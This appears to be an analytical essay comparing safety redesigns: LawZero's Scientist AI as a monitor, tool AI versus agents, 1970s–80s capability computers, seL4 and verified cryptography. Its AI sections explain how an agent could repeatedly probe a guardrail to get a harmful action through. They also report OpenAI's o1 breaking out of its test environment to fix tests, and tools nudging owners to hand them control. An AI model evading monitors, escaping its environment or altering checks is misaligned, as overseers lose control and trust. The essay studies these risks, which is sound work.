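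On 16 September, LawZero (2026) announced a much larger commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) describes the money as secured, but LawZero's "up to" means the total could be lower. The plans include an office in Berlin and dedicated computing facilities in Canada, with the data centre companies Hypertec and 5C. Solomon presented the investment as a way both to strengthen Canada's AI industry and to make AI safer. As with CHERI, governments are paying for early work that the market leaders have not chosen to do.

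Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to first use Scientist AI to monitor systems such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, rather than replace them. Scientist AI would estimate the harm that a proposed action might cause and block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold. LawZero aims to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

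This is an easier route to market, because AI companies could keep their models and add the guardrail. But the bound covers less of the danger in this role. It concerns coordinated errors by the predictor, whereas an agent could find scattered errors and exploit them. If a guardrail wrongly passed 1% of harmful actions, and these mistakes were independent, an agent that could try 300 variants would have a 95% chance of getting at least one through:

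1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

The predictor could fail in this way even if it had no goals. Limits on repeated attempts and other defences would help. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger safety system with independent checks and operational controls.

### Answers to the six questions

1. **What does it guarantee, and on what assumptions?** It offers a conditional limit on the chance that training produces a predictor that hides serious risks. The limit has no known numerical value, because nobody has measured its two terms. CHERI's guarantee is narrower, but a processor can enforce it on every memory access.

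2. **What must people replace?** A full version needs rewritten training data, a new training objective and a predictor trained from scratch. Developers would have to give up rewards for human approval and for results in the world. A company that uses Scientist AI only as a guardrail can keep its existing model and training methods.

3. **What does it cost to run?** No measurements of a working system are available. The costs would include repeated estimates by the predictor, delays while the guardrail checks an action, and useful actions that it blocks by mistake. A full replacement might also perform worse on the long tasks for which companies now train agents.

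4. **Does existing work still run?** Existing agents can keep working under a guardrail, provided that their operators give it access to proposed actions before the agents carry them out. Existing model weights would not carry over to the full design, although the text used to train them could, after rewriting.

5. **Does the first adopter gain if nobody else follows?** A bank or hospital that added a reliable guardrail could reduce its own risk straight away. An AI company that replaced its main model would take a bigger gamble, since its rivals could continue to train agents on outcomes.

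6. **Who pays?** Philanthropists paid for the start, and Canadian and German taxpayers may pay for most of the next stage. Companies that use the guardrail would presumably pay to run it. If they adopted the full design, they would also have to write off much of what they have spent on reinforcement learning.

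## Tool AI

Tool AI would answer questions, analyse data or produce designs for a person, who then decides what to do with them. Developers could keep the training methods that Scientist AI would replace, and they wouldn't need the world models and proofs of guaranteed safe AI. They would mostly have to leave something out, but authors differ on what, because "tool" has meant several things since 2012.

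### Three meanings of "tool"

The best-known version comes from Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Holden Karnofsky helped run GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and was explaining why GiveWell did not recommend the Singularity Institute, a small group concerned with the safety of future superhuman AI. The institute expected such an AI to pursue a goal, so it looked for a goal that would be safe. Karnofsky thought it had overlooked a simpler option, tool AI, which Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) had already discussed in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*.

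His model was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, which the driver can follow, change or ignore. In Karnofsky's description, a tool and an agent share their first step and differ in the second:

1. Both calculate which action would do most for some chosen measure, given a fixed set of data.
2. The tool displays this action, its likely consequences and the alternatives. The agent carries it out.

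A tool is an agent without the instruction to act. If it needed more data, its output could show people what to collect and why, and they might later let it collect some kinds of data by itself. Karnofsky expected most advanced AI to work this way because nearly all existing software did.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the institute, replied that the display step hides much of the difficulty. A planner can't show everything it has considered, so it has to select an explanation by some standard. If the standard is a good result for the user, a false explanation may score better than a true one. If the standard is the user's understanding, the program is still working out how to change a person's beliefs. People may also be unable to check some plans. The chess computer Deep Blue could justify a move only with a tree of billions of continuations. Yudkowsky also denied that most software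 gives advice. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds.

K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes a large collection of AI services as an alternative to a single general agent. Each service has a bounded task, such as translation or engineering design. Some services would be agents, and others would develop new services. The proposal leaves out a general agent that rewrites itself and pursues open-ended goals. Drexler argues that if the services together cover every task, such an agent adds danger and little value.

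Drexler uses cancer research as an example. Critics had worried that an AI told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. He replies that nobody would sensibly treat cancer research as one task. Separate systems could model cells, run experiments and compare proposals, while funders, doctors and regulators kept their present roles. He accepts that the same services would also make it easier for somebody to build the kind of agent the critics feared.

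*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines tool AI in terms of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system that combines all three at or above the level of top human experts is not a tool, and Aguirre wants governments to prevent companies from building it. Most other systems count as tools, such as a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, or the Go program AlphaGo, which is highly able but narrow. Systems that combine two of the properties still need careful management.

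The three definitions disagree about the products that companies now sell:

| System | Karnofsky | Drexler | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map service that displays routes | Tool | Acceptable service | Tool |
| Self-driving car | Agent | Acceptable service | Tool, because it is narrow |
| General assistant that only answers | Tool | Acceptable service | Tool, but riskier if highly able |
| General coding agent that runs commands for hours | Agent | Acceptable if the task is bounded | Depends on how able and independent it is |
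| General agent that improves itself and has open-ended goals | Agent | Left out | Forbidden |

Aguirre is also the only one of the three with a detailed plan for enforcement. His plan would cap the computation behind any AI model's output at 10^27 operations in total and its speed at 10^20 operations per second. By his rough conversion, that speed corresponds to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would reach the total limit in about 116 days. These limits would need regular tightening. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general AI improved at the same rate, performance that now takes 10^27 operations would take about 6 × 10^25 three years later.

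### Branwen's argument that tools become agents

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is the standard case against relying on tool AIs. Branwen argues that people will turn tools into agents because agents are worth more and become more intelligent.

The economic half of the argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule about processes in which only some steps get faster. If a person's checks take up a fraction h of a job, and AI makes the rest s times faster, the whole job speeds up by

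1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

Suppose a job takes ten hours, one of which is a person's review. If an AI does the other nine hours of work 100 times faster, that part takes 5.4 minutes and the whole job takes 65.4 minutes. The review now takes up 92% of the time instead of 10%. Without the AI, dropping the review would save one hour out of ten. With the AI, dropping it makes the job about twelve times faster. A company therefore gains more by removing the person as the AI improves.

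The person may also stop adding anything. Branwen describes chess tournaments where people played with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings before the game.

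Drexler accepts part of this. He expects people to hand over tactical decisions to AI, such as missile guidance and financial trades, where speed determines who wins. Strategic decisions are slower and mistakes in them are more serious, and an AI that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options. Leaders would therefore lose little by choosing for themselves. This is probably right about the final choice, but the AI would already have made most of the decision by selecting the options.

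The technical half of Branwen's argument is that even an AI that only answers questions gives better answers if it can choose what to learn from, how long to compute and which experiments to try. Suppose a program has to find the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a material melts. If it receives test results at random temperatures, it needs on the order of 1,000 of them to find the answer to within a degree. If it can choose each temperature, it can start at 500 degrees and halve the remaining range with each test, so ten tests are enough (2^10 = 1,024).

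AlphaGo shows the same effect in practice. It first learned to predict the moves in a fixed collection of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman only after it played against itself and could try positions that no human game contained. Branwen also argues that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer. That is true of the best possible systems, but a company can't use it to work out which one it can build at a reasonable price. Branwen concedes that agents are harder to build and can need far more computation to train.

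### From chat assistants to agents, 2022–2026

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it was close to what Karnofsky had described. It could write a program, but the user had to copy it into a file, run it, paste any error message back into the chat and ask for a correction.

Over the next few years, developers removed these steps. In 2023 OpenAI let ChatGPT search the web and run code. In 2024 Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer's mouse and keyboard. In early 2025 the company introduced Claude Code, which edits a programmer's files, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again without waiting for instructions. Aguirre wrote that autonomy still lagged behind AI models' other abilities at that point, but that companies were putting vast resources into it and had informally named 2025 the year of the agent.

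Their reasons were much as Branwen had predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives business sense and user demand as the reasons. Competition adds to the pressure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's application for a stock market listing as a plan to have AI improve AI. Mowshowitz says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

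Anthropic's revenue gives some idea of what agents earn. The figures below are run rates, which project the current pace of sales over a year. The company totals up to May 2026 come from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), and the last total comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The Claude Code figures come from inter.capital's *Meet the Father of Claude*, which is an investor's page and a weaker source.

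| Date | Anthropic, all products | Claude Code alone |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $87 million | Not yet released |
| December 2024 | $1 billion | Not yet released |
| Late 2025 | $9 billion (end of year) | $1 billion (November) |
| February 2026 | $14 billion | $2.5 billion |
| May 2026 | $47 billion | No figure |
| October 2026 | $81 billion | No figure |

One agent therefore brought in about 18% of the company's revenue in February 2026, a year after its release, and its sales had more than doubled in three months. Agents' total share was probably higher, since other companies build their own on Anthropic's models. But the totals don't show that agents caused the boom. Revenue grew more than elevenfold during 2024, before Claude Code existed, and about ninefold in 2025. Agents may have kept the growth going at a size where it would otherwise have slowed.

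In 2025, Aguirre said AI companies believe that customers won't pay thousands of dollars a year for a productivity tool, but that a company will pay that much to replace a worker. Another figure from the filing fits this reasoning. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that business users who don't write code bring in less than $75 a month on average, or under $900 a year. The comparison is rough because some of these people use agents too.

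Anthropic would now find it hard to go back, because it would have to give up a product that customers want while it has large bills to pay. EconoTimes reports that the company has made $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing. That is about eleven years of revenue at the October rate.

### Did acting make the models more intelligent?

Early evidence gave less support to the technical half of Branwen's argument. Language models got most of their general knowledge and skill from pretraining on a fixed collection of text, where the network doesn't choose its data or experiments. In the early 2020s this looked like good evidence that a tool could become very intelligent without acting.

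Later progress fit Branwen's argument better. Developers put more effort into reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI found that progress on benchmarks sped up at about the same time. Like AlphaGo, these systems learned first from human examples and then from their own experience. The timing doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the speedup, however, and much of what the systems can do still comes from text prediction.

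Some of Branwen's evidence also relies on too broad a meaning of "agent". He counts networks that decide which part of a picture to examine closely or which photographs to learn from next. These choices improve performance, but they are very different from sending emails or spending money. A developer could let a model make all of these choices, train it by trial and error in a closed environment, and still sell a product that only answers questions.

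Tool AI might not stay a tool in the sense that matters for safety. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, training AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whatever its developers intend. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. A tool AI trained with today's methods lacks the protection that consequence invariance is supposed to give Scientist AI.

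### Where tools do well

Narrow tools still exist. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's folded shape from its sequence of building blocks. Biologists use it constantly, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation of GPT-4, a general model from 2023.

Amdahl's law helps explain why such a tool can succeed. A biologist may spend an hour on a prediction and then months testing it in the laboratory, so an agent that saved the hour would barely shorten the project. The question is also precise, and an experiment can show whether the answer was right. Tools should last longest in fields like this, where the slow step lies outside the computer and people can check the results. Agents took over first in programming, where software runs a test in seconds. If robots come to do more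 of the laboratory work, agents will be more likely to replace tools in biology too.

*Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler's review of his own report, claims that the report's account fits today's AI quite well, even though language models differ greatly from what he expected. He has a point, because companies sell bounded services and the finished models don't rewrite themselves as they work. But one general model now does translation, programming and research, whereas he described many specialised systems. The limits on each task come mostly from the instructions and software around the model, which are easy to change.

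Rules could also make tools more attractive. Aguirre proposes strict liability, where the developer pays for any harm even if nobody can prove carelessness, for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A developer who showed that a system was weak, narrow or passive would face only the ordinary rules.

Suppose an agent would earn a company $50 million a year more than a tool would, but has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, so the company will prefer the tool if it has to pay for the damage, but the agent if other people bear it. However, a company with assets of $1 billion can't lose more than that, so even if it is liable, its own expected loss is only $10 million a year and the agent is still more profitable than the tool.

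Liability is therefore weakest against the largest disasters. Aguirre recognises this and would add personal liability for executives, court orders to stop dangerous projects, and licences that developers must obtain before building the most powerful systems. Branwen agrees that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

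### A few lines of code

Tool AI requires the least rebuilding of the proposals compared here. A company could quickly turn a coding agent back into an assistant by disconnecting it from the command line. Tool AI also offers the weakest guarantee, because the change is easy to reverse. Anyone with access to a capable model can make it an agent again by writing a short software loop. Within weeks of OpenAI opening GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, somebody had connected it to a command line and tried to make it run by itself.

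Aguirre concedes in a footnote that it may be hard to build a highly capable general system that people can't easily make autonomous. He suggests training models to plan poorly, or to avoid questions about what to do. Either would make the restriction harder to remove, but would also make the tool less useful and require much of the retraining that tool AI was meant to avoid.

A tool's advice can also lead its owner to turn it into an agent, even if no programmer is trying to get around the rules. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a tool asked for the best plan will consider every resource its owner has, including the AI itself. If the owner asks for the cheapest way to run a warehouse, the tool could correctly answer that the owner should let the AI run it.

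Even when a person remains in the loop, the protection depends on how closely they pay attention. If a tool proposed 1,000 commands a day, a person working eight hours without a break would have 29 seconds to judge each one. Branwen reports signs that work pressure was turning the operators of American military drones into rubber stamps. People who get good advice for months check it less, and a summary may omit the one drawback that would have changed their minds.

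### Answers to the six questions

1. **What does it guarantee, and on what assumptions?** In Karnofsky's version, nothing happens until a person decides to act. This limits harm if the person understands the proposal, has time to examine it and is free to refuse. It offers no limit on the probability of harm, and it does not stop people from misusing good advice.

2. **What must people replace?** Developers can keep their chips, networks and training methods. They would have to disconnect general models from the software that lets them act, and redesign the products that depend on it. Drexler's version would also divide general systems into bounded services, and Aguirre's would need limits on computing that governments could enforce.

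3. **What does it cost to run?** The main cost is people's time, and it grows in relative terms as the AI gets faster. It is small where experiments or legal procedures take months anyway, and very large in programming or trading.

4. **Does existing work still run?** Chat assistants, search engines and scientific predictors do. Coding agents do not under Karnofsky's definition, although Drexler would keep those with bounded tasks.

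5. **Does the first adopter gain if nobody else follows?** A hospital might, if a doctor has to approve each treatment in any case. An AI company that withdrew its general agents would lose revenue to its competitors straight away, unless liability made the agents more expensive than they were worth.

6. **Who pays?** Users pay for the hours of review, and developers give up the extra income from agents. Much of the benefit goes to people who would otherwise have suffered from an agent's mistakes, and they are often not customers of either.

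## Capability computers of the 1970s and 1980s

CHERI revives an idea about sixty years old. In the 1970s and early 1980s, engineers built several computers in which programs accessed memory through capabilities. Most had few users, and the public failure of Intel's iAPX 432 gave capability hardware a lasting reputation for slowness. But IBM's System/38 led to one of the best-selling business computers of its time.

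The word "capability" comes from Dennis and Van Horn's *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966). Several people's programs had begun to share one computer, and the two MIT researchers wanted to keep the programs apart while still letting them cooperate. They designed, on paper, an operating system that gives each running program a list of capabilities, called a C-list. Each entry identifies an object and the operations the program may perform on it. An object can be a segment (a stretch of memory that the system handles as a unit), a directory or another program. The program refers to an object by its place on the list, such as "entry 7", so it cannot even name an object that is not on the list.

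The design also lets programs offer services without exposing their data. Suppose a procedure calculates averages from confidential exam marks. A student's program can hold a capability that lets it call the procedure but not read the marks. The procedure runs with its own C-list and receives only one capability from the caller, so it can't access the student's other files either. CHERI's compartments have much the same purpose.

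*Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Henry Levy's book *Capability-Based Computer Systems* (1984), describes the first attempts to build capability systems. MIT students used a small one until the mid-1970s, though it controlled only a few resources, such as terminals and tapes. In 1967 a group at the University of Chicago began building the first computer designed to protect memory with capabilities in hardware, but never finished it.

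With C-lists, the computer had to look up an entry before it could fetch the data. Edge reports that this indirection performed poorly, and CHERI avoids it by keeping the bounds and permissions in the pointer itself. The older protection was also coarser. Two buffers in the same segment could still overwrite each other, whereas CHERI can give each its own bounds.

### The Plessey System 250

The British company Plessey was the first to get capability hardware working and the first to sell it. Its System 250 controlled telephone exchanges. *Architectural Features of System 250* (England, 1972) describes the machine as part of a programme that Plessey ran with the N.R.D.C., a public body that helped to finance British inventions. The first commercial capability computer therefore had some government backing.

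A telephone exchange has to run almost without interruption, so Plessey aimed for an average of 50 years between failures. Up to eight processors shared the same memory, and a faulty one could have ruined the work of the others. Plessey wanted capabilities mainly as protection against such faults rather than against attackers. They limited each program to the memory segments it needed, and the hardware often caught an error when a program tried to access memory outside them.

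*The Plessey System 250*, another of Levy's chapters, explains how a program reached memory. The program first loaded a capability into one of eight special registers, which are small storage slots inside the processor. A stored capability contained only the access rights and a position in a central table. The processor looked up the segment's address and size in that table and copied them into the register. The processor could then check each access using the register alone, so a program that read 1,000 items from one segment needed only one table lookup.

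The designers accepted one security weakness for the sake of speed. When a program called a protected procedure, five of the registers kept the caller's capabilities, and the procedure could use them all. Programmers could clear the registers first, but they had to remember to do it.

The System 250 was still in use in British military communications when Levy wrote. He suggests that any success it had came from its simplicity, which was possible because Plessey designed it for one limited job.

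### The Cambridge CAP computer

Roger Needham and Maurice Wilkes started the CAP project in 1970 at the University of Cambridge, where CHERI later began. By 1976 the university had its own capability computer, also called CAP. The university used it for everyday computing as well as research, but it was never a commercial product.

Needham and Wilkes wanted any program to be able to supervise others as freely as an operating system does, which made memory access complicated. A capability led to an entry in the program's own table, which led to a capability belonging to the program's parent, which led to an entry in the parent's table. According to *The Cambridge CAP Computer*, an ordinary user program needed four extra memory references to reach the data.

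A special unit remembered up to 64 recent results, so CAP could usually skip the chain. If the unit had the answer 95% of the time, for example, the average would fall from four extra references to 0.2:

4 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.2.

However, the unit also had to store information about the tables along the chain, which left less room for the segments a program was using.

CAP's users never needed most of this flexibility. They ran one supervising program with all the others directly below it, and the designers later felt that they had given the hierarchy too much importance. But the hierarchy was built into the way the machine found memory, so they couldn't easily remove it.

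Cambridge's programmers relied heavily on protected procedures, but creating one for every object took too much time and space. So for its own objects, the operating system used a kind of capability that took less of both but depended partly on programmers following a convention.

### Intel's iAPX 432

Intel started designing the iAPX 432 in 1975 and released it in 1981. In its annual report for that year, the company called it a "micromainframe" and promised it would make new applications possible. According to *The Intel iAPX 432*, also by Levy, designing and laying out its three chips took more than 100 person-years.

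The 432 treated almost everything as an object, including running programs and processors. Its hardware did jobs that an operating system normally does, such as sharing out processor time and allocating memory. It also created a new protected environment every time one procedure called another.

Reading a single byte could take four memory references:

1. The processor fetched the program's capability for the object.
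2. It used the first half of the object's number to find the right table in a central directory.
3. It used the second half to find the object's address and size in that table.
4. It fetched the byte.

Small caches on the chip held recent results. Levy considers the second and third steps comparable to the work any computer with virtual memory has to do, so only the first was extra work due to capabilities.

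Procedure calls were a more obvious problem. A call took 300 microseconds on early prototypes and less than 100 on later versions. Even at 100 microseconds, a program that made 5,000 calls a second would spend half its time on them.

*A performance evaluation of the Intel iAPX 432* (Hansen, Linton and colleagues, 1982) tested the chip within about a year of its release. According to the figure most often quoted from that period, the 432 ran typical programs at about a quarter of the speed of Intel's 80286 at the same clock rate. According to *the complex history of intel i960 risc* (2023), the 432 was much slower than its competitors and slower even than the 8086, an older processor that Intel had designed as a stopgap because the 432 was late.

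By 1983 universities and customers had just over 100 Intel 432 systems. Levy partly blames Intel for marketing the 432 before the hardware and software were ready. Meanwhile IBM had chosen a version of Intel's stopgap processor, the 8086, for its personal computer, and most PCs still use descendants of the 8086.

### Why the 432 was slow

In *Performance Effects of Architectural Complexity in the Intel 432* (1988), Robert Colwell, Edward Gehringer and Douglas Jensen tried to find out how much of the processor's slowness came from the idea and how much from its execution. Colwell later explained why this was difficult, in messages that Smotherman reproduces in *Intel 432 (1975-1985)*. Nobody builds an expensive processor twice to see what one decision changed, so researchers can only alter the finished design piece by piece in a simulator.

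They found several separate causes:

- The compiler for Ada, the main programming language of the 432, put every procedure in its own protected environment, even when two procedures belonged together and needed no protection from each other. This wasted 25–35% of the processor's throughput.
- Weaknesses in the instruction set wasted another 5–10%.
- The chip lacked ordinary features that make processors fast. For example, it had no registers for data, so even intermediate results went through memory.
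- Intel's object system had a cost of its own. Even with the other problems corrected, Colwell and his co-authors expected it to make the processor two to three times slower.

If the first two losses were independent, correcting both would have made the 432 about 1.4 to 1.7 times faster:

1 / (0.75 × 0.95) ≈ 1.4 and 1 / (0.65 × 0.90) ≈ 1.7.

Colwell concluded that the 432 was slow because Intel "got some basic things wrong", not because of its objects. This can be true even though objects made it two to three times slower. If a program took ten times as long on the 432 as on a conventional processor, and objects made it 2.5 times slower, then the other problems made it four times slower, since 2.5 × 4 = 10.

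But a corrected 432 would still have been hard to sell. A processor that takes two to three times as long to do the same work has an overhead of 100–200%, and protections with an overhead above about 10% have rarely been widely adopted. So although the study shows that most of the blame does not lie with the underlying idea, it does not show that Intel's version could have succeeded.

The slowdown by a factor of two to three covers the whole object system, which did far more than check memory accesses, so it doesn't measure the effect of capabilities alone. CHERI does much less in hardware, and its slowdown on standard benchmarks is far smaller.

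Cantrill (2008), in *Revisiting the Intel 432*, admires the study but thinks it blames the idea too little. The object system used chip space, and presumably money and the designers' attention, so Intel cut back on registers and caches. In that case, some of the "basic things" went wrong because the idea was so ambitious. Smith (2015), in *resurrecting the Intel iAPX-432 32-bit microprocessor*, agrees that chip size forced some of the choices, but not all of them.

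Cantrill is probably right about a chip designed in the late 1970s. His argument is weaker today, at least for larger processors, because CHERI adds so little area to a core like Codasip's that a designer no longer has to give up registers or caches to make room for capabilities.

In 2026 a hobbyist known as MarkTheQuasiEngineer built a small computer around a 432 and wrote a program for it by hand, without Intel's compiler. Hackaday's *Just How Bad Was The Intel IAPX432?* (2026) reports that the program calculated 2,048 digits of pi, and that an 8086 took 2.5 times as long with the same method. This supports the view that the compiler caused much of the 432's slowness. But one program is a small test, and this one suits the 432, which handles 32-bit numbers directly while the 8086 works with 16 bits at a time. The program probably also needed few of the procedure calls that made the 432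 so slow.

### Judging a redesign by its first version

Later capability processors were likely to be slow too if capabilities were the main reason the 432 was slow, but a better design might perform well if the compiler and the lack of registers were mainly to blame. Anyone who looked only at the 432's total speed could not tell which was true, and might have rejected the approach that CHERI later took.

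Newer systems can also be misjudged by their first versions. MicroPython ran about three times faster on Morello after researchers corrected the first port. The first version of any redesign tends to make the idea behind it look worse than it is, because its compilers and tools are new while those of its rivals have had years of improvement.

Supporters of a failed redesign can also misuse the distinction, since they can always blame poor execution. To support that claim, they need evidence like the simulations of the 432, which changed one feature at a time. A customer in 1982 had to buy the whole system, including the bad compiler, so it made no difference to them which part was slow.

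### IBM's System/38 and AS/400

IBM announced the System/38 in 1978 and delivered the first machines in 1980. It sold them to businesses for databases and processing transactions such as orders and payments. At first, customers could program them only in COBOL and RPG III, two languages for business software. *The IBM System/38* remarks that this was a very traditional market for such an advanced design.

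The System/38's pointers were much like CHERI's. Each was 128 bits long, and hidden tags protected it from forgery in much the same way. Programs could therefore store pointers next to ordinary data, which the other three machines did not allow.

When a program uses a pointer, the machine checks the tags and then translates the address into a physical memory address. Like ordinary computers, it keeps recent translations in a small, fast store so that it doesn't have to follow a long chain of tables for each access.

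IBM's System/38 also had a simple way to handle pointers that outlive their objects. It never reused a segment number, so an old pointer led to an error instead of to somebody else's data. Its 40-bit numbers allowed more than a trillion segments, enough to last about 35 years at 1,000 new segments a second.

Compilers for IBM's System/38 produced instructions for an imaginary machine, and the system translated these into instructions for the real processor before running the program. IBM could therefore change the hardware and supply a new translator, while customers kept their software.

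Keeping a program's intermediate instructions became valuable on the AS/400, which IBM introduced in 1988 as the successor to the System/38 and sold in the hundreds of thousands. In 1995 IBM moved the AS/400 to a different family of processors. Most customers didn't have to recompile their programs, because the system could translate the stored instructions again. Customers who had deleted these instructions to save space had to recompile from source code.

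The System/38's capability protection became weaker over the years. From the start, the machine had two kinds of pointer. An authorised pointer contained the right to use an object, like a normal capability. It was fast, but the object's owner could never revoke the right. An unauthorised pointer contained only the object's identity, so the machine had to look up the user's rights each time. This was slower, but the owner could withdraw access.

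IBM later gave up some speed for more control over access. At the AS/400's stricter security settings, ordinary programs can no longer store access rights in their pointers. The tags remain, so a program still can't forge a pointer, but having one no longer proves that the program has permission to use the object. Businesses often need to withdraw access, for instance when an employee leaves, and this is hard in a pure capability system.

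So the AS/400 shows that a computer descended from capability hardware can sell very well, but not that customers wanted capabilities. They bought a complete business system with a built-in database from a supplier they knew, and IBM's guarantee that their programs would keep working probably mattered more to them than the pointers. Many of their programs must also have spent much of their time waiting for disks, which would have hidden part of the slowdown from protection.

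### Four machines and too many differences

The four machines differed in almost every way that could have affected their success:

| Machine | Extra work to reach memory | Main use | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plessey System 250 | A table lookup when a program loaded a capability | Telephone exchanges, military communications | Still in military use in 1984 |
| Cambridge CAP | Four memory references, usually avoided | University computing and research | Never sold |
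| IBM System/38 | Address translation, sometimes a check of the user's rights | Business databases | Became the AS/400, with weaker capabilities |
| Intel iAPX 432 | Three memory references, often avoided | General-purpose computers | Just over 100 systems by 1983 |

The two commercial machines that lasted, from Plessey and IBM, each had a clear purpose, and each company supplied both the hardware and the operating system. Apple was in a similar position when it introduced memory tagging. Intel sold a general-purpose processor with a new operating system and a poor compiler, and hoped that other companies would build on it. Plessey offered reliability and IBM offered a convenient business computer, so neither relied on customers to value capabilities for their own sake.

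Four cases are too few to establish that redesigns succeed when one company controls the whole system. IBM also had a huge sales force and loyal customers. Plessey's market was small and partly military, so its machine could last for years without selling widely. CAP did what its university needed and never had to find a buyer. All four used capabilities, so we can't tell from them how the same companies would have done with conventional designs. Codasip's cores with and without CHERI allow the kind of comparison that Colwell had to simulate.

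*Issues in Capability-Based Architectures*, the last chapter of Levy's book, argues that capability computers could probably be as fast as conventional ones, and that many early ones were slow because of their particular designs. CHERI's results at least roughly support this. Levy also expected the fate of capability computers to depend on whether programmers adopted object-based programming. Programmers did adopt it in the 1990s, with languages such as C++ and Java, but they ran these languages on conventional processors.

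## Verified software and Rust

Some redesigns need no new hardware. Formal verification and the programming language Rust both give strong guarantees on ordinary processors, and both are used in software with millions of users. Verification has been adopted mostly in small components, while Rust is now spreading through some very large products.

### The proof of seL4

seL4 is a small kernel that keeps the programs on a computer apart and controls what each may access. It does this with capabilities, but it keeps them in software, in tables that other programs can't write to, much like the C-lists of the 1960s.

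In 2009 researchers at NICTA, an Australian research institute, finished a proof that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows. The specification describes how the kernel should respond to every request. A program called Isabelle checked each logical step of the proof. The proof rules out the kernel overflowing a buffer, following a null pointer or looping endlessly. The researchers also found 144 faults in the C code that testing had missed.

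The seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Designing and writing it took about two person-years, and the proof took about 20. Of the proof effort, 11 person-years were specific to seL4, and the rest went into tools and general proofs that other projects could reuse. Ammann's figure of 27 person-years probably covers more of the work around the proof.

Twenty person-years for 8,700 lines is 435 lines per person-year. At that rate, MySQL's four million lines would take more than 9,000 person-years, and the real figure would probably be higher, because the parts of a large program interact in more ways.

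The first proof assumed that the compiler translated the C correctly, that the assembly and start-up code had no errors, and that the hardware worked as described. Researchers later removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors by proving that the machine code matches the C. They also proved that, in a suitably configured system, one program can't change or read another's data without permission. Information can still leak through timing, which these proofs don't cover, and the programs that run on the kernel can still have errors.

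### DARPA's helicopter

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme tested whether such proofs would stop real attackers. It began in 2012 with a small quadcopter drone, and a team of professional hackers easily took over the original version. Researchers then rebuilt the drone's software with verified components and languages that rule out memory errors. The hackers had six weeks and access to the source code, but they did not find a way into the new version.

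The programme then moved to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Its mission computer ran too much existing software on Linux to verify it all. The engineers first put the old system, unchanged, in a compartment on top of seL4. They then moved the camera software into its own compartment and rewrote some critical parts.

In 2015 the hackers started with full control of one compartment and could not break out of it. In a flight test in February 2017, malicious software attacked the mission computer from the camera and from an infected USB stick. It disabled some subsystems, but the helicopter kept flying safely with the safety pilot's hands off the controls.

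The result is strong evidence that a verified kernel can contain an attack. It provides less evidence about the unverified software in the compartments, which the hackers could still damage. If they had started inside the compartment that steers the helicopter, the kernel would have let them steer it.

### Verified cryptography

Most people who use verified software do so unknowingly, when their browser sets up an encrypted connection. Since 2017, Firefox has included code from HACL*, a verified library developed by Inria (a French research institute), Microsoft Research and others. Chrome and Android use Google's encryption library, BoringSSL, which contains arithmetic code that MIT's Fiat Cryptography project generated along with proofs of its correctness. Linux kernel developers have adopted code from both HACL* and Fiat Cryptography.

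Encryption suits verification unusually well. A standard defines each function by a mathematical formula, so the specification already exists and rarely changes. The functions are short, and a verified version can replace the old one without changes to the rest of the browser. It can also be just as fast. HACL*'s first contribution to Firefox, a function for agreeing on secret keys, ran faster on 64-bit processors than the code it replaced.

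Testing is also particularly weak here. The numbers are so long that a program has to split them into pieces and carry digits between the pieces, and a mistake in one carry might affect only one input in 2^64. A computer that tested a billion random inputs a second would need about 585 years to try that many. An attacker who understands the mistake may be able to construct an input that triggers it directly.

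The proofs show that the code computes the right formula, and the HACL* proofs also rule out some ways of leaking secrets through timing. They don't show that the encryption method itself is unbreakable or that the browser uses it properly.

### Where verification did not spread

Developers adopted verification for small, critical software components with a clear specification that rarely changes. Browsers, databases and general-purpose operating systems mostly don't fit that description. Their developers change the code every day, and each change can break a proof that somebody then has to repair. Meignan--Masson and colleagues conclude that formal verification does not scale to the complexity of modern databases.

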